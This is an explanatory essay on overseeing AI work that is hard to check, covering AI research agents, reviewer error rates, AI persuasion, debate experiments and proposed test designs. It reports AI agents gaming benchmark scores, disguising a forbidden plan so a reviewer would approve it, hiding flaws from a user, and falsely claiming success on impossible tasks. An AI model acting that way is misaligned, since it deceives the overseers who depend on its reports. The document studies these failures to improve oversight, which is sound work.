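AI agents did much better on alignment research that a program could score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models. Each agent, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score based on several benchmarks. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

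For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically shifted each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Testing the winner again on something new removes this bias, and Chen and colleagues did so with automated audits and the unseen benchmark.

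Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Monitoring programs flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that an AI reviewer would approve it. Of the flagged methods, only the lucky resubmissions scored well, and none was among the methods that the researchers reported.

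The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors noticed. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and also made the final decision on each suspected case, so the judge may have had the same blind spots as the researcher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Before each run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change after seeing the result, and a monitor compared that description with the code. Fluent writing couldn't raise the benchmark score, much as it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof, but it could still affect what a reader thinks the score means. People had also made many of the decisions behind the score. They had chosen the ten behaviours, selected and tested the benchmarks, and decided how much loss of ability to tolerate.

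In a later part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating and testing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an automated audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. These scores cover only ten behaviours, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit. They therefore don't show that an AI system made its successor almost as well aligned as Anthropic's researchers had, although a report could easily make that claim. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limited coverage and warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

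### Errors planted in papers

Researchers can measure how often reviewers accept bad papers by planting errors, much as they do with proofs. Baxt and colleagues (1998) planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in a report of a fictitious drug trial and sent it to a medical journal's reviewers. Of the 199 who recommended a decision, 15 recommended accepting the paper, 67 revising it and 117 rejecting it. On average, the reviewers found only about a third of the major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

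These reviewers accepted a bad paper only 15 times in 199 (7.5%), but they had ten chances to notice something seriously wrong. If a reviewer has a one-in-three chance of spotting each major error, independently of the others, she will spot at least one of ten about 98% of the time. If the paper has only one major error, she will miss it two times out of three. A convincing but wrong report is more likely to resemble the paper with one error.

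Schroter and colleagues (2008) found similar detection rates at the *BMJ*, another medical journal. They planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to the journal's reviewers, who found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average. Training the reviewers made little difference.

AI reviewers also had trouble with such errors in 2025. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son and colleagues collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21% of the errors. Only about one in sixteen of the problems it reported matched a known error, although some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. For the *FLAWS* benchmark (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues used a language model to insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims. GPT-5 identified 39% of them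 when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. Later models may well do much better.

These tests probably make reviewing look easier than it is for open-ended work. They use planted errors, which somebody had to think of, or retracted papers, whose errors somebody eventually found, so they can't include errors that a whole field overlooks. Experiments with proofs have the same limitation, but it matters less there because a careful expert can usually find the error in a short proof.

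### Work that is made to look successful

The agents that resubmitted their models were trying to get a better score for the same work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has seen many other cases of this apparent-success-seeking, mostly on tasks that are hard to check. For example, he asked a model to build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning. The questions in its first version gave away an intermediate answer. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention the problem. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

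Greenblatt often has a second AI system review the work, which helps only partly. When an AI worker sets up its own reviewer, it sometimes writes instructions that lead to a gentler review. Some write-ups convince the reviewer that the worker has achieved something it hasn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt has told the reviewer which kind of cheating to look for. Without such a hint, reviewers miss much more cheating.

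He has also seen reviewers' ratings match actual progress poorly, partly because runs that cheat achieve less but look better. Someone who keeps the highest-rated of several runs may therefore be selecting for cheating. This is the same problem as selecting proofs by a fallible grader's verdict, except that here the model may have written the work in a way that misleads the grader.

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is that developers train models on hard-to-check tasks with graders that reward work for looking good. He suspects a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning in the models, rather than deliberate sabotage. Much the same would follow from Bowkis and colleagues' argument about training on human approval.

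This is one practitioner's account, based mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt says his use of AI is unusual because he gives agents very difficult projects and lets them work alone for long periods. He couldn't always tell whether a model was misrepresenting its work or had failed to understand the task. In April 2026, he estimated about a 70% chance that the exact problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks that were as demanding for the models available then. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

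Several measurements bear on his account, though they cover very different tasks.

| Reported by | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bowkis and colleagues, citing Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, impossible coding tasks | Tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time |
| Bowkis and colleagues, citing OpenAI | GPT-5.5, impossible coding tasks | Falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases |
| Redwood Research, citing Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible tasks, with clear instructions not to cheat | Cheated about 20% of the time |
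| Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, alignment research scored by benchmarks | Monitors flagged 2.4% of methods |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, two open research questions | The researchers found no significant cheating |

Any claim of success on an impossible task must be wrong, just as any claimed proof of a false statement must be. The high rates show that models often falsely claim success rather than report failure, at least in this situation. But these tasks are easy to check, so the results don't test Greenblatt's claim that the problem is worse where checking is hard. Testing that claim would require a reliable way to detect misleading work on the tasks where it is hardest to detect.

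The study by Kirgis and colleagues is some evidence against him, since its research questions were open-ended and hard to check. The agents abandoned their more impressive initial claims when the experiments failed, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. Seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it in advance had instead expected the agents to cherry-pick results. Assistants working for the main agents misreported findings five times, but the main agents, which had instructions to check the assistants' work, caught all five.

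Part of the difference may come from the newer model and those instructions. It also depends on what counts as cheating. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments, while some of their collaborators thought that giving up early and writing a negative paper was close to cheating. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. That resembles the early stopping that Greenblatt complains about. Although the failed attempts looked finished, the agents didn't claim that they had succeeded. When they first handed in their papers, they reported that their own reviewer still recommended rejection.

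### What makes AI persuasive

An official who reads a memo may have no experiments to rerun and no reviewer's report, which leaves more room for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who were good at changing minds. In the main experiments, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text message with a person or an AI system.

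The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and had paid time to prepare. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

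Someone who comes to support a policy after hearing good arguments for it hasn't made a mistake, and people can reasonably disagree about many policies whatever arguments they hear. These results are evidence of false acceptance only if people were persuaded by false claims.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Counting inaccurate claims as well improved the prediction, which suggests that they also helped persuade people.

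With only 13 groups, the difference between the two percentages is weak evidence. The correlations also can't show why more claims go with more persuasion. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. Only the last explanation would clearly match the finding that form sways people who grade proofs.

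The evidence that people didn't notice inaccurate claims is stronger. Participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A person could check each claim separately, but checking 37 of them at five minutes each would take about three hours, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

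Optimising for persuasion may also make claims less accurate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025, also led by Hackenburg, in which filling a message with factual claims did more to make it persuasive than personalising it or using a larger model. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This resembles what happens when a fallible grader selects proofs, although the experiments don't show that the errors became harder to notice.

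The 2026 study found that some AI systems made more accurate claims, on average, than the human persuaders did, while others made far less accurate ones. So an AI adviser won't necessarily mislead people more than a human one.

The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about decisions that officials make soon after being persuaded.

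### Debate and advice on contested facts

Other experiments used claims with known answers, so researchers could count mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some followed a debate between two AI systems on opposite sides, while others consulted a single system that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong. Those who followed a debate were more accurate by roughly 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the topic. The gain was largest among people who already held mainstream views.

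This supports using debate rather than a one-sided adviser, though a persuasive policy memo is more likely to come from a one-sided adviser than from a debate. It doesn't show that debate can uncover every kind of error, because the claims were short and each side could look for evidence that the other had left out. A long argument with a flaw that neither side can find would be a harder test.

Advice from a single AI system can make people's judgements worse even when the system correctly identifies most falsehoods. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, but on average its fact-checks didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed that headline less.

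Wrong advice can do more damage when it comes with an explanation. Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about false news more often than honest ones did. But people found a deceptive explanation less credible when its reasoning didn't support its conclusion. Faulty reasoning can therefore make people doubt an argument outside mathematics too, but this offers little protection against an explanation that reasons validly from an invented fact.

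None of these experiments measured how often people accept wrong policy advice. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes and donations, and the others tested short factual claims. The participants also weren't officials with time to study a memo and colleagues to consult. Officials might catch more errors, or they might trust a well-written memo because they have many others to read.

The results are still relevant to individual claims in a memo. A reader in a hurry may well accept an invented sales figure in the memo on sugary drinks, especially among dozens of other figures. A second AI system arguing against the tax might help, if it can find the real figure and raises the issue of the border, which is missing from the memo.

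## How could one test whether a lesson from mathematics transfers?

Researchers often can't test directly whether a lesson from proofs applies to policy memos, because nobody knows which memos are wrong. They can instead try the same oversight method in several domains where they know the answers, remove the advantages of mathematics one at a time, or look for open-ended tasks whose answers somebody happens to know.

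### The same method in several domains

Most studies of the first kind compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. An official with an AI-written memo is in much the same position.

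*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest early comparison. Language models judged arguments by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, on nine sets of questions with two possible answers each. Either two copies of Gemini debated, or one copy acted as a consultant and argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of question, but whether debate beat having no help depended on the type.

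| Questions | Debate compared with answering unaided |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, where the judge can't see the passage | Better for three of four judges, but worse than simply giving the judge the passage |
| Mathematics with code, logic, science and general knowledge | Better for one judge, no clear difference for another, worse for the weakest judge and for the strongest |
| Questions with images | No clear difference for the one judge that could read images |

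Mathematics and coding were tested here as a single task, solving school word problems with short Python programs. The significance tests pool that task with the other questions in its row, so the table can't show whether debate works differently in mathematics and in logic. It does suggest that debate helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. A proof grader has the whole proof, whereas an official may have a memo but not its sources.

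The judges' mistakes are more informative. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 were about general-knowledge questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In six of those, the judge went wrong because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. A judge that reasoned better would probably have avoided most of the logic mistakes, but the ambiguous questions would still have had no single right answer.

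Those models are now very old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer ones on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models, where the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of the critic's first message.

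Adding a critic helped in both puzzle pairings but in only one of the three programming pairings. Elasky and colleagues found a more useful explanation than the difference in domain. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. One of those judges worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

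Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. But anyone who wants to use a critic in a new domain can first measure both conditions there, using work with known verdicts. Elasky and colleagues hope the mechanism extends to fuzzier tasks but say their experiments don't test this.

### A trend in one domain and none in another

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, asked whether a verifier has to be more capable than the model it checks. Their verifier gives no verdict. It reads an answer, and the researchers record how likely it considers each token. If it gives the *T* tokens of an answer the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, its surprise is

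$$(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T)^{-1/T}.$$

High surprise suggests an error. A verifier's surprise is 2 if it gives every token a 50% chance and 10 if it gives every token a 10% chance.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, surprise detected errors better when the verifier was much more accurate than the model it checked (a correlation of 0.63, *p* = 0.03). The correlation was not significant on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (0.12), or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (−0.22). Gorbett and Jana suggest that catching an error in trivia requires knowledge that the model being checked lacks. They think a verifier of similar ability can catch errors on MMLU because models with different training make different mistakes.

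This is plausible, but the results are weak evidence that the domains differ. The *p*-values imply only about a dozen pairs of models each for TriviaQA and MMLU. With so few pairs, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.65, which includes the TriviaQA figure. The contrast with GSM8K is somewhat better supported, since the same calculation gives a range of about −0.66 to 0.33. The real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a model.

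Using surprise as the signal may also explain the mathematics result. On GSM8K, having the verifier solve the problem and comparing the two answers detected errors far better than surprise did (0.90 against 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters. A study that finds a significant effect in one domain but not in another should test whether the two effects differ before concluding that a lesson failed to transfer.

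### When fewer of the answers are wrong

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It argued for the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, instead of 50%. Judges of those questions were more accurate with consultancy than with debate, the reverse of the earlier result. But with debate they were still much better at rejecting wrong answers.

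Both can be true. In an invented example, a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones with consultancy, and 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones with debate.

| | Half of the answers are wrong | 12% of the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy with consultancy | 57.5% | 86.0% |
| Judge's accuracy with debate | 67.5% | 80.8% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers with consultancy | 46% | 10% |
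| Wrong share of accepted answers with debate | 37% | 7% |

As with the proof grader given harder problems, the share of accepted answers that are wrong changes even though the false acceptance rates stay the same. Applying the 80% figure to a new domain therefore wouldn't show how far to trust accepted work there.

Accuracy ranks the two methods differently in the two columns, but the wrong share of accepted answers ranks them the same way. It would do so for any mixture. If *f* is the false acceptance rate, *s* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *p* the share of answers that are right, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong are

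$$\frac{f}{s}\times\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Changing the mixture changes only the second factor, which is the same for both methods. The first factor is 0.84 for consultancy and 0.59 for debate, so debate still does better.

This holds only if *f* and *s* stay the same, and they may change in a new domain. Judges in the study accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant would have chosen them itself than when the researchers had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because models make genuine mistakes on harder questions. An experiment that assigns or plants errors may therefore underestimate how often judges accept natural ones.

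The value of *s* can also fall sharply. Suppose a rule that fails work after a single bad review passes 80% of correct proofs and 8% of wrong ones, a wrong-to-correct ratio of 0.1. If the same rule passes only 5% of good memos and 4% of bad ones, the ratio is 0.8, and a more lenient rule could easily do better.

### People as judges

The judges in these studies were language models. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used human judges in *Confirmation bias* and told them that the AI system was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions, which concerned law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language.

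In the first of two experiments, 192 people questioned the system before answering, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. That half was 73% accurate and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant overall benefit. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by always believing the system. When the system was wrong, though, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. If only one answer in four is wrong, even a 12-point improvement on those answers raises overall accuracy by 3 points, which is easy to miss in an experiment.

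In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw the system's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. Half of them received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, which didn't improve their accuracy (73% against 74%). Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer were also right 73% of the time.

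Recchia and colleagues included no mathematics, so their study can't show whether the bias is weaker there. Researchers could adapt the study to proofs by giving graders more time, telling only half of them that a strong model rated the proof correct, and checking whether the extra time helps that half less.

Debate did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues. They had people read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who consulted a single adviser. The debate group started lower, which may explain part of its gain, and its final accuracy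 was not far above chance.

Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit transfers to related questions the debate hadn't covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But they report a *p*-value of 1.0 for that increase, so it isn't evidence of transfer.

The results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant. A method that helps a model judge proofs may therefore not help a person judge them, even in the same domain.

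### Taking away the advantages of mathematics

Proofs and memos differ in many ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. The second design keeps the proofs but takes away from graders, one at a time, the things that make mathematics easier to oversee. Researchers still know which proofs are wrong.

Suppose researchers want to know whether checking work step by step would help people who review policy memos. They collect proofs written for university exercises. Half of the proofs are wrong, and several mathematicians have agreed on which ones. Graduate students grade them, some reading each proof as a whole and others judging every step before giving a verdict. In the standard condition, the students have a reference solution and 30 minutes, and every exercise asks for a proof of a true statement. Each of the other conditions differs from the standard one in a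 single way.

| Condition | Change | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| No reference solution | Graders see only the exercise and the proof | Nobody has a model answer for the memo |
| False premises | A fifth of the exercises ask for a proof of a false statement | The memo may start from a wrong assumption |
| Importance | Every proof contains several slips, and graders must decide whether any of them breaks the argument | Most faults in a memo aren't fatal |
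| Less time | Graders have five minutes | The official is busy |
| Disagreement | Three graders with different written standards vote | Experts disagree about what a good memo needs |

The main outcome is the false acceptance rate. Researchers would also have to report the share of correct proofs accepted, because a method that rejects everything never accepts a wrong proof. In the last condition, they would count as wrong only the proofs that fail under all three standards.

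Suppose that in the standard condition, graders who read the whole proof accept 30% of the wrong ones and graders who go step by step accept 18%, a gain of 12 points. If the gain disappears when graders have to judge importance, that counts against recommending the method for memos, because reviewing a memo always requires judging importance. The case against it would be stronger if step-by-step graders did worse than whole-proof graders, perhaps because a list of small slips distracted them from the fatal error. A gain that disappears only in the five-minute condition matters less, since an organisation can give its reviewers more time.

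Such an experiment would have to be large. With 100 gradings of wrong proofs per method, the margin of error on the gain is about 12 points, as large as the gain. With 1,000, it is about 4 points, or about 5 on the difference in gain between two conditions. Testing two methods under six conditions would then take 12,000 gradings and more than 5,000 hours for the wrong proofs alone. Language models would be much cheaper graders, but model judges have had mixed results, which is a reason to repeat at least the most important conditions with people.

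This design can identify which property a lesson depends on, which comparing domains can't. But changing one thing at a time may miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. A grader without a reference solution might cope with 30 minutes but not with five, so a final condition should make all the changes together. The work would still be a proof, and a memo may differ from a proof in ways that nobody thought to imitate.

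### Substitutes for work that nobody can mark

The third design uses open-ended work itself. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute suggest two substitutes for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and researchers can find out the answers to both.

One suitable test uses a task that is easy for an expert to supervise but hard for anyone else. For example, health economists could grade memos about a sugar tax, and new officials could then review the same memos with and without an AI critic. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues work roughly like this, with experts supplying the answers and non-experts judging.

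The weakness is that researchers can count only the errors that experts recognise. Physicists in 1880 would have marked a student wrong for denying the ether. The need for reliable marking also tends to exclude the fuzziest questions. Recchia and colleagues used questions with two options and an answer that experts had verified. They could not have used a question on which experts disagree, but such questions are a large part of why policy advice is hard to oversee.

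The other substitute is a completed research project whose results appeared too late to be in the model's training data. Researchers can ask the model the original question and compare its conclusion with the known one, much as Kirgis and colleagues did with two unpublished papers. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes and code from partway through a project and seeing how well it continues the work compared with people.

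Timing makes this difficult. A result from last month is unlikely to be in the model's training data, but other researchers have had little time to find errors in it. After five years, they may have replicated it several times, but it will probably be in current models' training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with older training data, because more projects have finished since that data was collected. Researchers would then learn how an older model behaves and have to guess whether a newer one behaves the same way. Another problem is that a model may be right when its conclusion differs from the published paper's.

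Neither substitute directly tests whether anyone can combine many findings that share a hidden assumption. To test this, Bowkis and colleagues propose having agents forecast sets of related events. One set might be ten events that all depend on the same interest-rate decision. The outcomes would eventually show whether an agent had allowed for the connection. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This exercise has a known answer, but only for errors that somebody thought to hide.

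### Would training on checkable tasks be enough?

Overseeing fuzzy work would be easier if models learned to do that work well from tasks that a program can check. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the view that continued reinforcement learning on a broadening set of mostly checkable tasks will also improve models on other tasks, including fuzzy ones that are hard to supervise.

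Bowkis and colleagues give a good reason not to count models' success at writing as evidence for Amodei's view. No program can check whether an essay is good, but they argue that people judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on human feedback about it, or on a model's criticism of its own drafts. They think this explains the success better than training on checkable tasks does. Amodei's view could still be right, because training on code and mathematics might improve a model's judgement elsewhere.

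Some evidence suggests that training can have effects beyond the check developers used. In the prover-verifier game, only a small model judged the solutions during training, but people also found them easier to judge. The training methods that Anthropic's research agents developed improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Both results support Amodei's claim only weakly, because people in the first study judged the same kind of word problem and the benchmarks in the second measured the same kinds of behaviour.

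The evidence on the other side is also indirect. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects, which is mostly checkable work, but were poor at judging when to abandon an idea. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how their two most accurate participants had researched questions. They then had it write similar records for new questions and use them to answer, but it did no better than when they just asked it the question. That was a small amount of training on an old model. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training debaters with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

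None of this isolates the effect of checkable tasks, because developers train models on many kinds of task at once. A more direct test would take two copies of one model and give only one of them extra training on mathematics and code. Both would then assess research reports with flaws that experts know about and non-experts usually miss. If the extra training helped, that would support Amodei's view, at least for flaws that experts can see.

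Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can directly measure the improvement for flaws that experts can't see. They imagine training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model could predict their results perfectly and still design a bad experiment.
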